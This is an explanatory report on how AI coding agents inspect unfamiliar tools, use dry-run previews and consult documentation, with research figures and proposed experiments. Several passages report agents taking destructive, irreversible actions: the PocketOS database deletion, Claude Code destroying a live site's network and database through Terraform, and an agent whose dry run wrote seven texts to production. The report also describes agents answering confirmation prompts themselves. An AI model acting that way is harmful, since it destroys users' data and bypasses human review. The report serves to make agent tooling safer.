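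A text search can speed up the fourth step. The agent searches for operations that have effects and then checks which ones its command can reach.

| Effect | What to search for in a Python program or shell script |
|---|---|
| Writing | Files opened for writing, `>` in a shell script, SQL `INSERT` and `UPDATE` |
| Deleting | `unlink`, `os.remove`, `rmtree`, `rm`, SQL `DELETE` and `DROP` |
| Sending | HTTP requests such as `requests.post`, email libraries, `curl`, `git push` |
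| Spending | Calls that create cloud machines, charge a payment method or use a paid service |

The search needs to include commands that start other programs, such as `subprocess.run` in Python, because the deletion may happen in the second program. Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search can miss deletions when a program builds a command from pieces of text, chooses a function while it is running, or triggers a database rule that deletes related records.

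In four common situations, an agent cannot fully determine what a tool does from the code on the machine. The first is a compiled program without its source. An agent can extract readable strings from the file, which may include web addresses or SQL commands, but it cannot reliably tell from them when the program uses each one.

A remote service is even harder to inspect. The source of a client program shows the request it sends, but the code that acts on that request runs on the vendor's machines. The PocketOS agent could not have learned anything about Railway's backups by reading the source of `curl`. For such services, the agent depends on the vendor's documentation.

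Some programs also fetch code when they run. An installation script might download a second script and pass it straight to the shell. The agent can download and read the second script first, but the server may deliver a different version when the installation script runs. It is safer to save the file, read it and run the saved copy.

The agent may also be reading a different version from the one installed on the machine. A project's public repository usually shows the latest development code, while the user may have an older release. For Python packages, `pip show --files` lists the installed files without importing the package, so the agent can read them as text. If it can find the source only online, it should look for the release that matches the installed version number.

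### Scripts inside skills

A skill's documentation and any bundled scripts are in the same folder, so the agent can usually read both. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) advises users to read a third-party skill completely before using it, including its scripts, reference files and external links, and to compare each with the skill's stated purpose. This advice is hard to follow in full, because the same guide says bundled scripts are there "for execution rather than for reading". Running a script saves tokens because only its output enters the agent's context.

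The two recommendations are compatible if someone reads the skill once, before installation, and the agent runs its scripts later. Destefanis does not specify who should read it. A user who has inspected the skill can reasonably let the agent run its scripts unread. But if the agent installed the skill itself, or the user added it without looking, nobody has inspected it, and the agent does not usually open the scripts when it uses the skill.

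The guide allows the agent to read a script when its internal logic matters. An agent that does not know whether anyone has inspected the skill should use this exception to read any script that could delete, send or spend something. The skill's short description is unlikely to help the agent decide which scripts those are. It is limited to 1,024 characters and is meant to explain what the skill does and when to use it, so the author may have no room or reason to list side effects.

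Destefanis also warns that a model may preview only part of a file that it reached through a chain of links, and then act on incomplete information. The guide therefore recommends linking every reference file directly from the main one and adding a table of contents to files longer than about 100 lines. An inspection can also become outdated, since a skill that fetches web content may receive different instructions after the user has approved it. The guide draws on Anthropic's documentation and common experience, and reports no measurements of how often agents read scripts or miss parts of files.

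### An invented purge command

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove records from before 2024 from a company's customer database. The machine has an invented Python program called `recordkeep`, which the agent has not used before. The help text for its purge command is short:

```
Usage: recordkeep purge --before DATE [--store NAME] [--yes]

Delete records created before DATE.

  --before DATE   cutoff date, as YYYY-MM-DD
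  --store NAME    record store to purge (default: from config)
  --yes           do not ask for confirmation
```

This is enough to write `recordkeep purge --before 2024-01-01 --yes`. Althoubi's verifier would accept the command, because the program exists, the syntax is valid and the help text lists both flags. The agent might also reason that the company has nightly backups, so somebody could restore the records if the purge went wrong, and nothing in the help text contradicts this.

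According to the manual page, the default store is set in a file called `recordkeep.toml`. The agent opens the file and finds that the default is the customer database, so it has the right target. The file also has a setting for a backup folder, but the manual page describes that setting only under a different command that creates backups.

The developer also provides an MCP server with a tool called `purge_records`, which takes the same date and store parameters. The server marks the tool as destructive and idempotent, and as neither read-only nor open-world. If the harness shows these hints to the model, the agent learns that the purge can destroy data and that repeating it with the same arguments has no further effect. The agent already knew that the command deletes records, and it can't tell from the destructive label whether the command deletes the backups too.

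The agent then opens the installed source and finds the function that handles the command:

```python
def purge(before, store=None, yes=False):
    config = load_config()
    store = store or config["default_store"]
    db = connect(store, token=os.environ["RECORDKEEP_TOKEN"])
    if not yes:
        confirm(f"Delete records before {before} from {store}?")
    ids = db.find(created_before=before)
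    db.delete(ids)
    prune_snapshots(config["backup_dir"], ids)
```

The last line is the first sign that the command affects the backups. From the name, `prune_snapshots` might remove only the old records from each backup, or clear out backups beyond a certain age. The agent has to follow the call to find out:

```python
def prune_snapshots(folder, ids):
    for snapshot in Path(folder).glob("*.snap"):
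        if contains_any(snapshot, ids):
            snapshot.unlink()
```

In Python, `unlink` deletes a file, so the function deletes every backup that contains any of the purged records. Last night's backup contains them because they were still in the database then, and so does almost every earlier backup made since they were created. The purge would leave the company with hardly any backups of its current records.

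The developer may have had a good reason for this, such as a legal duty to erase old customer data everywhere. The code works as intended, and the fault is in the help text. The confirmation message would not have helped either, since it mentions only the records.

| Question | Help text and manual page | Schema and hints | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Flags and date format | Parameters and types | The same, plus the default values |
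| Target | The named store, or the default in `recordkeep.toml` | The store parameter | Confirms how the program chooses the store |
| Scope | Records before the date | Some destructive change | Those records and every backup that contains one |
| Reversibility | No information | No information | The program keeps no copy of the deleted backups |
| Credentials | No information | No information | The token in `RECORDKEEP_TOKEN` |

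The source also shows that the function searches the whole backup folder without checking which store a backup belongs to. If two stores share the folder and use the same record numbers, purging one store could delete the other's backups. The agent can check for this by reading the configuration and listing the files in the folder.

The code does not show whether the company has another copy of its backups elsewhere, whether the database server keeps deleted records for a time, or what else the token permits. The agent would have to check the server's documentation or ask the user, and it now has a specific reason to do so before it runs the purge.

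## Dry-run and preview options

The agent in the `recordkeep` example had to trace two functions to learn that the purge would delete backups. A preview option could have listed those files with a single command, provided it covered backups as well as records. A dry run can show what a command would affect when the documentation doesn't, because it uses the real files, records and settings.

Reading about a preview option is separate from running it. The command `git clean` deletes files that Git is not tracking, and an agent can learn about its `-n` preview option by reading the help text. When the agent then runs `git clean -n`, it starts the deletion program and relies on that program not to delete anything.

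### How a dry run works

In a dry run, some programs follow their normal path but skip the steps that make changes. Henrik Warne, a software developer, built one that generates reports from a database, uploads them to a server and sends emails. Each major phase checks for the `--dry-run` flag and, if it is set, prints what it would do. The dry run still logs on to the server and lists the files there, which confirms that the server is reachable. The drawback is that every phase needs its own check. If a developer adds a phase and forgets the check, the dry run carries out that phase for real.

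Other programs separate planning changes from making them. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing servers and other infrastructure through configuration files, has one command that lists the changes (`terraform plan`) and another that makes them (`terraform apply`). One of Warne's readers does this more simply by writing programs that print shell commands instead of running them, and sends the output to the shell once it looks right. Forgetting to check for dry-run mode is less dangerous with this design, because the planning code does not normally contain the code that makes the changes.

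Previews in widely used tools differ in how much of the real operation they cover. The table includes `make`, which builds software by running the recipes in a makefile, and `kubectl`, the command-line program for Kubernetes. Kubernetes runs applications across many machines.

| Preview | What it contacts | What it computes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rsync --dry-run` | The source and the destination | The files it would copy or delete | The transfer of file contents |
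| `git clean -n` | The local working folder | The files it would remove | The removal |
| `make -n` | Local files | The recipes that would bring the targets up to date | Most recipe lines, but not all |
| `terraform plan` | The existing remote objects | The changes that would make them match the configuration | The changes themselves |
| `kubectl --dry-run=client` | Nothing receives the planned request | The object it would send | The server's checks |
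| `kubectl --dry-run=server` | The Kubernetes server | The final object, after defaults and checks | Saving the object, and whatever saving would set off |

The file-copying program `rsync` has one of the stricter standards for dry runs. According to *rsync(1)*, its itemized list of changes should be the same in the dry run and the real run, and any difference is a bug unless it comes from deliberate trickery or a failed system call, such as when the disk fills up partway through. The same page recommends a dry run before using `--delete`, which removes destination files that are not in the source.

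With a preview, an agent can see a harmful effect before it happens. This works only if the tool has a preview that makes no real changes and follows the same path as the real run. The situation must also stay the same until the real run, and the agent must read the output and act on it.

### Tools without a preview

Many operations have no preview. A reader of Warne's post had used the preview in Amazon's command-line program to correct a command before running it, and wished Google Cloud's program had one too. Warne thinks dry runs suit programs that a user starts with a command, but are poorly suited to those that wait for messages and react to them. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs reported Crane's complaint that Railway's API did not prompt for confirmation before the PocketOS deletion.

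An agent that guesses the name of a dry-run option may use one that does something else. *Dry run in Git*, a tip on a site for programmers, points out that `git commit -n` is short for `--no-verify`. An agent that assumed `-n` meant a dry run, as it does in `git clean -n`, would create a real commit and skip some of the checks that normally run first. Reading the help text for `git commit` would have prevented this.

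An agent can sometimes build its own preview. In *CLI Tools That Support Previews, Dry Runs or Non-Destructive Actions*, Janetakis suggests running `find` with a file pattern to list the matches, then repeating the command with `-delete` if the list is right. For text replacements, he uses `diff` to compare the result with the original before changing the file. These previews are safer than an unknown program's dry run because the first command has no instruction to delete or overwrite anything.

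### Previews that make real changes

The `-n` option of `make` is a documented exception to the idea that a dry run does nothing. GNU's manual explains that `make -n` still runs any recipe line that begins with `+` or contains `$(MAKE)`, the usual way for one makefile to start another. It also still runs recipes that update included makefiles. Suppose a recipe contains this line:

```
rm -rf build && $(MAKE) all
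```

`make -n` normally prints commands without running them, but it does run lines that contain `$(MAKE)`. If a line deletes the `build` folder and then calls `$(MAKE)`, the folder is deleted, and only the second `make` is limited to printing, because `-n` is passed on to it. A line that sends the output of `$(MAKE)` to a file would likewise overwrite that file. After another developer reported this behaviour as a bug, Wheeler (2022), in *GNU Make bug report*, called it "a pretty important exception" and wanted the option's summary to state it.

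A preview can also fail because of a programming error. dsiacci's *My agent's dry-run wrote seven texts to production* describes an agent that was preparing short descriptions of a company's website in seven languages. Its written instructions were to make no changes except with `--dry-run`. On 15 September 2026, the agent ran the script's help, read the code for the dry run, and then ran the create command with the flag once for each language. The script wrote all seven texts to the live site.

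The cause was the position of the `--dry-run` flag. The script used argparse, Python's standard library for reading command-line options, and accepted the flag before or after the subcommand. When the flag came first, the subcommand's parser reset it to its default, off. As a result, `--dry-run create` performed a real write instead of the preview that `create --dry-run` gave. A colleague had committed a fix four days earlier, but nobody had updated the copy on the agent's server. The damage was slight because the company kept the texts.

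This is one person's account of one incident, but anyone can reproduce the parser's behaviour in a few lines of Python. The agent had done the recommended reading and still missed the error, because it was in how the script handled its options, not in the dry-run code. The agent noticed 11 seconds after starting the loop, when the output contained no lines marked as a dry run and seven responses confirming that the server had created something. If it had previewed one language and checked the output before continuing, it would have written one text instead of seven.

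Another of Warne's readers reverses the default in data-repair programs, so they change nothing unless the user explicitly asks. With that design, losing the option would have turned a real write into a preview.

Kubernetes has a similar trap for agents that write their own web requests. According to the Kubernetes documentation, adding `?dryRun=All` to a request prevents it from changing anything, but `?dryRun` without a value allows side effects. Admission controllers, which check or alter requests before the server saves them, can also cause unwanted changes, so the server fails a dry run that would trigger a controller with side effects. For controllers that users add, this protection works only if the developers declared the side effects correctly.

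A dry run in Kubernetes requires the same permissions as the real operation, so a user can't make these previews safe by giving the agent a token that only allows dry runs.

### Previews that follow a different path

A preview may not catch every error. `kubectl` has two dry-run modes because its original dry run took place entirely on the user's machine. For example, only the server validates the names of custom resources, which are object types that users add to the system, so a local dry run accepts a name that the server will reject (Kubernetes, 2019).

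The server mode applies the server's checks but stops before saving the object. According to Knative, a platform for running applications on Kubernetes, this means that the controllers that normally act on a saved object do nothing, no part of the application starts, and the server does not contact external systems. An agent could therefore get a clean preview for an application that crashes as soon as it starts. Some details in the output, such as generated names and network addresses, will probably differ in the real run, so the agent should not copy them into later commands.

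The agent can cause a mismatch itself by previewing one command and running another. According to Git's manual, `git clean` normally deletes nothing without `-f`, but `git clean -n` works without it. The agent therefore has to edit the command after the preview, and may change more than it intended. Adding `-d` extends the deletion to untracked folders, `-x` includes files Git is set to ignore, and a second `-f` allows the removal of other Git repositories inside the folder. A preview without these options would not show the additional items they would delete.

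### Changes between the preview and the real run

A preview can go out of date. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes to the system can make the final effect differ from an earlier plan, and advises users to recheck the final plan before applying it. The option `-refresh=false` speeds up planning by not synchronizing Terraform's records with the existing objects, so the plan may be wrong from the start.

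Terraform's remedy is to save the plan with `-out` and apply the saved file. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, Terraform then performs only the changes listed in that file. HashiCorp's hosted version automatically discards a saved plan if the recorded state changes before someone confirms the plan. An agent that saves a plan should treat the file as confidential, because it can contain passwords and other sensitive values in readable form.

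A plan can still be safe after the system changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses a simulator to test agents' operations under conditions such as an agent having read outdated information or someone else having changed the system. Each condition has a harmful version and a harmless one, in which the same signals change but the operation's requirements still hold. A rule that cancels an operation after any change would stop it in both versions. Stopping a harmless operation matters little if the agent can quickly make a new plan, but on a system that changes constantly, the agent could never finish.

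### Output that the agent does not act on

Terraform users can lose data even though the tool has a good preview. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent destroyed the site's live network, services and database. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Chandler adds that the agent was trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud division restored the data within 24 hours after Grigorev paid for faster support.

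Grigorev wrote that he had "treated plan, apply, and destroy as something that could be delegated". When an agent handles all three, no person has to look at the plan. The plan may not have given the agent a clear warning either. If Terraform's records are wrong, a plan can list every deletion accurately and still look like the cleanup the agent intended. The reader has to know which of the listed objects are in use, and the output may not include that.

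A confirmation prompt doesn't ensure that an agent reads the preview if the agent answers the prompt itself. By default, `terraform apply` shows a new plan and asks for approval. Docker, a container software company, argues that such prompts protect people because a person pauses to read them, whereas an agent can reply "y" within milliseconds. An agent can also put the preview and the real command in one line of shell code, so that both run before the model sees any output.

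### Advice from developers of tools for agents

Developers who build command-line tools for agents recommend dry runs mainly because agents guess. In *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*, Poehnelt argues that a preview matters most for creating, updating and deleting, where an invented parameter can destroy data. He built a command-line program for Google Workspace with agents as its main users, and it comes with skills that can include the standing instruction "Always use --dry-run for mutating operations".

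Poehnelt's dry run validates the request locally without contacting Google's servers, so it has the same limits as `kubectl`'s client mode and can't catch a wrong target.

Pixir's *Agent ergonomics* (2026), a design decision for an open-source agent program, requires every tool, command and development script with side effects to offer a dry run that reports the planned action and the resources it would touch. For a file, the report could include the path and the number of bytes the tool would write. Pixir's developers say they require this because agents otherwise run destructive actions to "see what happens". They accept that every new tool will need extra work, but expect that adding previews later would take more work.

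One of Warne's readers gives a different reason: an agent such as Claude Code can learn what a program does by running its preview and inspecting the output. This is reasonable only if the preview is known to work.

The option must also be easy to find. Kubernetes' developers replaced a separate `--server-dry-run` flag with `--dry-run=server` because usage had shown that the existing arrangement was "too hard to find and not obvious enough", according to *KEP-576* (2018), the dry-run design document. That experience came from Kubernetes users in general, not from a study of agents. Poehnelt's and Pixir's recommendations are also design advice, with no measurements of whether dry runs reduce agents' mistakes.

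### How often agents use previews

No study appears to have counted how often agents run a preview when one is available. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) sorts agents' turns by behaviour, such as editing a file, running a test or only reading, but its table has no category for dry runs. Like a dry run, Althoubi's verifier works before a command runs, but his results measure the verifier's accuracy rather than how agents behave.

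A researcher could count how often agents use previews by giving them tasks whose commands have a working dry run, without mentioning it in the instructions. The researcher would then check the log to see whether the agent ran the preview before the real command, with the same target and options. Some previews would also need to show a harmful effect, so that the researcher could record whether the agent changed its plan, since an agent gains nothing from previews if it runs every command regardless.

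## How often agents read before first use

No study appears to have measured how often agents read about an unfamiliar tool, unprompted, before they first call it. Researchers have measured related behaviour, such as how often coding agents open documentation files and whether agents search a service's documentation before their first write. Their figures range from about 2% to 100%, largely because they are percentages of different things.

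### The rate and its denominator

The rate is the share of first uses of unfamiliar tools that follow an unprompted inspection of the tool. Each operation counts separately, so one program with four subcommands can account for four first uses. An inspection counts only if it covers the operation the agent then runs and the model receives the text before writing the call.

Researchers should count first uses separately when an instruction file tells the agent to read the help text, because reading it then shows that the agent follows instructions, not that it would have read the text without being told. They should also separate cases where the harness has already put the tool's full description in the prompt, since the agent may have nothing left to look up.

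The choice of denominator can change the result a great deal, as four invented sessions show.

| Session | What the agent does | Unfamiliar tools | First uses | First uses after reading | Calls | Calls after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the help for a command, then runs it ten times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | Runs three programs once each without reading | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
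| C | Reads the help for one subcommand, runs it, then runs three other subcommands of the same program | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| D | Runs a command, gets an error, reads the help and runs the command five more times | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | | 6 | 9 | 2 | 23 | 16 |

A researcher could report any of these figures from the same logs:

- In three of the four sessions (75%), the agent read about an unfamiliar tool at some point.
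- Of the 23 calls, 16 (70%) came after the agent had read about the operation.
- The agent read something about two of the six tools (33%) before first calling them.
- The agent read about the operation before two of the nine first uses (22%).

Only the 22% is the rate defined above. The session figure sets a low bar because one look-up anywhere in a session is enough. The call figure depends heavily on repeated calls, and session A alone supplies ten of the 16. Session D raises both figures even though the agent read the help only after an error. The PocketOS agent said it read nothing before it made the deletion, so that call would add one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, whatever the agent read afterwards.

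### Documentation in 557 coding sessions

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on real work. Gao and Chen sampled 559 sessions from the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (2026), which contains sessions that developers contributed from their work with several command-line coding agents. In the 557 sessions with usable events, 3,033 of the 94,813 events (3.2%) involved documentation.

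Gao and Chen identified documentation by its file path. They counted an event as a consultation if the agent read, searched for or discovered a document. Writing and editing documents made up most of the remaining events.

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with any documentation interaction, including writing | 316 of 557 | 56.7% |
| Sessions in which the agent read documentation | 286 of 557 | 51.3% |
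| Consultations that the agent initiated itself | 1,010 of 1,615 | 62.5% |
| Consultations that followed a failure | 156 of 1,615 | 9.7% |
| Consultations of API references | 37 of 1,615 | 2.3% |
| Failures after which the agent's first move was to read documentation | 109 of 2,034 | 5.4% |

The 56.7% overstates how often agents read documentation, because in 28 of those 316 sessions the agent only wrote it. Two more sessions contained only events that Gao and Chen could not classify. Without these 30 sessions, the share falls to 51.3%.

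The self-initiated share also overstates how often agents decide on their own to read about a tool. Gao and Chen looked for each consultation's trigger only in the four events before it, so if a user had asked for the reading earlier, their method would usually count it as self-initiated. They also found that 33.7% of consultations were of agent instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which they describe as files that agents "were told to follow". An agent that opens such a file has not necessarily decided to learn about a tool. Another 23.7% were of working notes, such as plans and review logs, that agents write for their own use.

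Agents consulted API references, the category closest to documentation about a tool, 37 times, so they did so in at most 6.6% of the sessions. Some of the 89 README consultations and 17 consultations of examples may also have concerned tools, but the categories do not separate a tool's README from the project's own. The categories are also provisional. Fixed rules left 54% of documentation events unsorted, so Gao and Chen had a language model label most of the file paths involved, and nobody has checked those labels by hand.

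After a failed test, failed build or tool error, agents most often started by reading code (31.0% of the 2,034 episodes) or retrying the same action (19.9%), and they usually did not turn to documentation. In 15.6% of episodes, Gao and Chen found no recovery action within the period they examined. Seven of the 11 documentation-reading episodes with a visible outcome ended in a fix, so reading documentation may have worked well, but 11 episodes are too few to compare it with other methods.

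Agents tested and built less often just after a consultation. They ran a test within the next three events after 0.5% of consultations, compared with 2.2% of other events. For builds, the figures were 0.4% and 2.5%. Both differences remained after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the task, the position in the session, the session's length and the agent family. They don't show that reading makes agents careless about testing, because agents followed one document immediately with another in 27% of cases, and an agent has little chance to finish reading, edit the code and test it within three events.

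### What these sessions leave out

The Peking University figures cover files in the project's repository and a few explicit calls to documentation tools. They exclude websites, docstrings (explanations inside source files) and whatever the harness loaded into the context at the start. They would normally also exclude a command such as `man rsync` or `git clean --help`, because it names no documentation file in the repository. Reading a tool's source code would count as reading code, not documentation.

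These gaps make the figures underestimate how often agents read about tools, but the instruction files and working notes inflate them. The two errors may be of very different sizes, so none of the percentages can be treated as a minimum or maximum for the rate.

The main problem is that the analysis has no count of first uses, and a larger sample would not fix this. Gao and Chen did not list which tools each agent used for the first time in a session, and they could not have told from session logs which of those the model already knew from training. Only 15.2% of documentation events came before the agent's first write, but an agent can meet a new tool at any point in a session, so later reading may still come before a first use.

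Gao and Chen found documentation events in 62.6% of Claude Code sessions and 37.2% of Codex sessions, but they advise against treating this as a difference in behaviour. One agent family does most of its file work through shell commands, and they found no documentation events for it until they extracted file paths from the text of those commands. Anyone counting `--help` requests would likewise have to examine the full command, because the name of the tool called is often just the terminal.

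### Searching the documentation before the first write

The closest measurement of how often agents read before first use comes from an experiment on a different question. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a tool changes without notice after an agent has learned to use it. The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Agents could search the current documentation with a separate tool, and the researchers recorded whether they searched it before their first write. Since the services were new, the models could not have learned their exact interfaces in training.

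Six models took part, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. Among agents with no earlier experience of the service, the frequency of searching depended on what the tool definition left out:

- When only the documentation gave the names of the fields, agents searched it in every run.
- When the definition gave the range of a number but not its meaning, agents searched in 70% of runs. For example, an agent might know that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not which end is highest.
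- When the definition probably listed all the fields, agents rarely searched. Xu and colleagues report no search in 135 of 144 first tasks on services where the versions differed in a field name or in structure.

These differences suggest that agents look things up when they can tell that information is missing. A model cannot easily write a call without the field names, but it can choose a priority from 1 to 4 without knowing what the numbers mean. In about three in ten runs, the model did so without looking up the meaning. Reading matters most in this case because the service accepted a wrong number and gave the same response as for a right one.

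The 70% figure is not yet an estimate for agents in general. The searches were unprompted only if the system prompt didn't point the agents to the documentation. Even if it didn't, a tool named `docs_search` in a short list of tools is a strong hint. A developer's machine has no comparable reminder that a program has a manual page. The experiment also recorded whether the agent searched before its first write, not whether it read about each operation before using it.

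Agents mostly stopped searching the documentation after they had completed one similar task in the same conversation. They searched before their first write in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the service had changed since the earlier task. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrote, "I could search docs again, but I already know the format". Skipping the search is sensible when the tool is the same, but after a change the agent is treating an unfamiliar operation as one it knows.

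The result affects how researchers should define a first use. An agent with notes on the tool from last week may behave, on its first call of a session, like an agent that has just used the tool. If a study mixed agents with and without such notes, its average would not describe either group accurately.

A tight limit on actions may also lead agents to skip the manual. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited memories containing an outdated constraint. The agents rarely checked the source record when they could use two of their six actions for verification, but they checked it in 88.7% of cases when they could use four.

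### Comparisons of MCP and the command line

The two available controlled comparisons of MCP and command-line tools do not report counts of help requests.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave six models the same operations in both forms and ran them in a simulated household, a web shop and a set of science tasks. The two runs diverged in 94.3% of the 2,004 pairs, usually early on. The agents had nothing to discover, because in both forms the harness sent the model a full description of the available operations at every step and told it to answer with one of them. The command-line version accepted only registered operations, so a request for help would have counted as an error.

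The comparison does show that having the description in the context is not enough to prevent failed actions. In the web shop, 1.5% to 31.2% of attempted actions failed with the command line, depending on the model, and 0.4% to 22.4% failed with MCP. In one command-line run, the agent put single quotes around a search for "men's dress shirts", and the parser treated the apostrophe as the closing quote. Reading more about the shop's search command would probably not have prevented this error.

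*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in ordinary harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on a real GitHub repository. It mentions Steinberger's argument that agents treat a new program as one more Unix command and read its `--help` output when they need it. The task could not test this because it required `git` and `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which models are likely to know well. The main measures were tokens, the names of the tools called and the number of tool descriptions sent, so a request for `gh --help` and a real `gh` command could both appear as a shell call.

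Alier Forment and colleagues used seven harnesses, including Hermes. Because Hermes uses deferred loading, its logs could have shown how often a model asks for a description before calling a tool. But Hermes did not report which tools the OpenAI models called, so they left it out of their analysis of tool calls.

In an earlier trial, the same researchers attached GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs and checked which tools the agents used. The agents used only the MCP tools in six runs, only the shell in six, both in six and no tools in three. Instructing them to use the available interface made little difference. It would have been wrong to assume that the agents used the tools described in their prompts in many of these runs, including the six in which they read the MCP tool descriptions and then used only the shell.

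### Counts of commands and opened skills

Several other studies count what agents do in a terminal, but in categories too broad to isolate reading about a tool.

In *FACET* (2026), most of 1,270 successful trajectories began with a turn in which the agent only observed. Three commands, `cat`, `python3` and `ls`, made up 69.5% of all commands run. Agents therefore tend to look around before they act, but listing a folder or printing a data file teaches them about the task, not necessarily about the program they will run. The sample excludes failures, so we can't tell from it whether unsuccessful agents look around less. The *SWE-chat* data show a similar pattern over almost two million tool calls, with reading and searching more common soon after a user's request and editing more common later.

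Counting commands by program name does not show how often agents request help text. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) lists `git` as a single entry with 17,796 occurrences among the agents' actions, so any requests for Git's help text are counted together with commits and deletions.

Skills are easier to study because opening one leaves a clear record. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reports that agents read the available workflow skills in nearly every run of one benchmark. In another, they did so less consistently in investment banking and law than in management consulting. In a small in-house test by Vercel, the company behind Next.js, agents did not open a documentation skill in 56% of cases. These results vary so widely that the task and the wording of the skill's description could matter as much as the model.

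*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) is a planned study of what affects whether agents open a relevant skill, with 20,400 trials using two models in four harnesses. Each trial offers an agent a relevant skill, and the basic condition has an empty instruction file and no request to use skills. Before the main trials, each task and its skill must pass a check in which Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, opens the skill in all 60 attempts. This check helps the study detect what lowers the rate, but it selects tasks on which that agent already reads reliably, so the basic condition will not give a natural rate for every combination of model and harness.

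Lee and colleagues also explain why even a fairly high rate of reading may not be enough. If an agent needs four skills and has an independent 60% chance of opening each, it opens all four only about 13% of the time. The same calculation applies to a task with four unfamiliar operations.

### Human developers

In their review of earlier research, Gao and Chen report that human developers rely more on code and colleagues than on documentation. The agents in their sessions also favored code, reading it about six times as often as documentation after a failure. Unlike people, however, they seldom turned to someone else first, and went to the user first in only nine of the 2,034 episodes.

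Gao and Chen suggest that documentation specialists have long wanted developers to consult documentation as readily as these agents did. The comparison is loose because the agents mostly used instruction files and their own notes, and the review gives no equivalent percentage for people. The review therefore doesn't establish whether agents read about a new tool more often than developers do.

Reliance on past success also has a human counterpart. Xu and colleagues compare it to the Einstellung effect, in which people who have solved several problems with one method keep using it when a simpler one is available. They do not claim that the two have the same cause.

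### An experiment to measure the rate

Measuring directly how often agents read before first use would require tools that no model has seen. Researchers could write several dozen small command-line programs and MCP servers, each with accurate help text, a manual page or README, and readable source code, and place them in ordinary-looking projects. The task would name the tool or make it easy to find, but neither the system prompt nor the project's files would mention reading about it. The harness would use deferred loading for the MCP tools.

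The tools should differ in how obvious it is that the agent lacks information. Some would be impossible to call without reading, because the agent could not guess the arguments. With others, the agent could make a plausible but wrong guess, for example about an end date that the program excludes or a `--force` flag that also deletes backups. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the rate of reading first could be close to 100% for the first kind and much lower for the second, so the researchers should report the two rates separately. They should also separate operations that only retrieve information from those that delete or send something, and run the latter in a sandbox.

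Running each task under four conditions would help to explain a low rate:

| Condition | What changes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | The documentation is available and no instruction mentions it | The rate itself |
| Instructed | The prompt tells the agent to read the documentation first | Whether the agent can find the documentation and understand it |
| Supplied | The prompt contains the documentation | Whether the text is enough for a correct call |
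| Removed | The tool has no documentation | How often a guess succeeds |

If agents rarely read the documentation unprompted but find the right page when instructed to, the problem is habit. If they fail to find it even when instructed, the documentation may be too hard to find. If they usually succeed with the documentation removed, the tools were too easy to guess, and skipping the documentation was reasonable.

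The researchers would need to set the counting rules before the first run. They would log the name of every tool and the full text of every command, and count an inspection only if the model received its output in a turn before the call. A line such as `recordkeep purge --help; recordkeep purge --yes` would not count, because both commands run in the same turn. Reading the help for a different subcommand would not count either.

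A study should test several models, each in more than one harness, because a harness may have its own rules about reading. A minimal one such as Mini-SWE-Agent would be a useful baseline. Every session should start without notes or memory from earlier ones, and the limit on calls should be high enough that an agent can read and still finish the task.

With 400 independent first uses per model and a true rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. Ten runs with the same tool are not independent, since one prominent README could affect all ten, so testing new tools would add more information than repeating runs. If an agent seems to read every time, far fewer trials are enough. Lee and colleagues calculate that reading first in 60 out of 60 trials would support a rate above 95%, with 95% confidence.

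The researchers could build a second set of tools by taking common programs, changing what one option does in each, and updating the help text to match. An agent that reads help text only for unfamiliar programs would do well on the invented tools and badly on these.

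## What reading first costs and what it saves

Looking up every command prevents some wrong guesses, but it also makes an agent read information it already has. Whether this is better than never looking anything up depends on how much the agent has to read, how often its guesses are wrong and how serious a wrong call is.

### What an agent spends on a look-up

A look-up uses tokens, usually more than once, because the page stays in the history that the model processes again at each step. A page of 4,000 tokens that an agent opens 40 steps before the end of a session adds about 160,000 tokens of input. Model providers commonly charge less for repeated text, so the bill grows by less than the token count suggests.

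The look-up also takes at least one step, which can require more processing than the page itself. If the history has reached 50,000 tokens, a separate step to fetch a 300-token help text makes the model process all 50,000. The agent can avoid most of this extra processing by requesting the help text in the same response as another call it needs anyway, such as one that lists a folder. Each step also takes time, and if developers penalise extra steps in training, they also penalise reading first.

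The page also takes up room in the context, even if the agent needs only one line of it. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites research showing that language models perform worse as the context gets longer, even before it is full.

### Looking up commands in a simulation manual

In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026) measured individual look-ups. They built an MCP server that lets agents operate PFC, a commercial program that simulates soil as a mass of particles. PFC has thousands of commands, which change between versions and rarely appear in training data, so the server has one tool that searches the manual by keyword and another that browses it level by level.

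In one example, an agent wants to set the velocity of a ball. A search for "ball velocity" returns ten matches, with the right command, `ball attribute`, at the top. Opening that page brings the total to 3,381 tokens. If the agent only browses, it guesses the path `ball velocity`, which does not exist, and gets a list of the 20 commands for balls. It then opens `ball property`, which covers something else, before it finds `ball attribute`. With these two mistakes, browsing takes 4,291 tokens, about a quarter more than searching.

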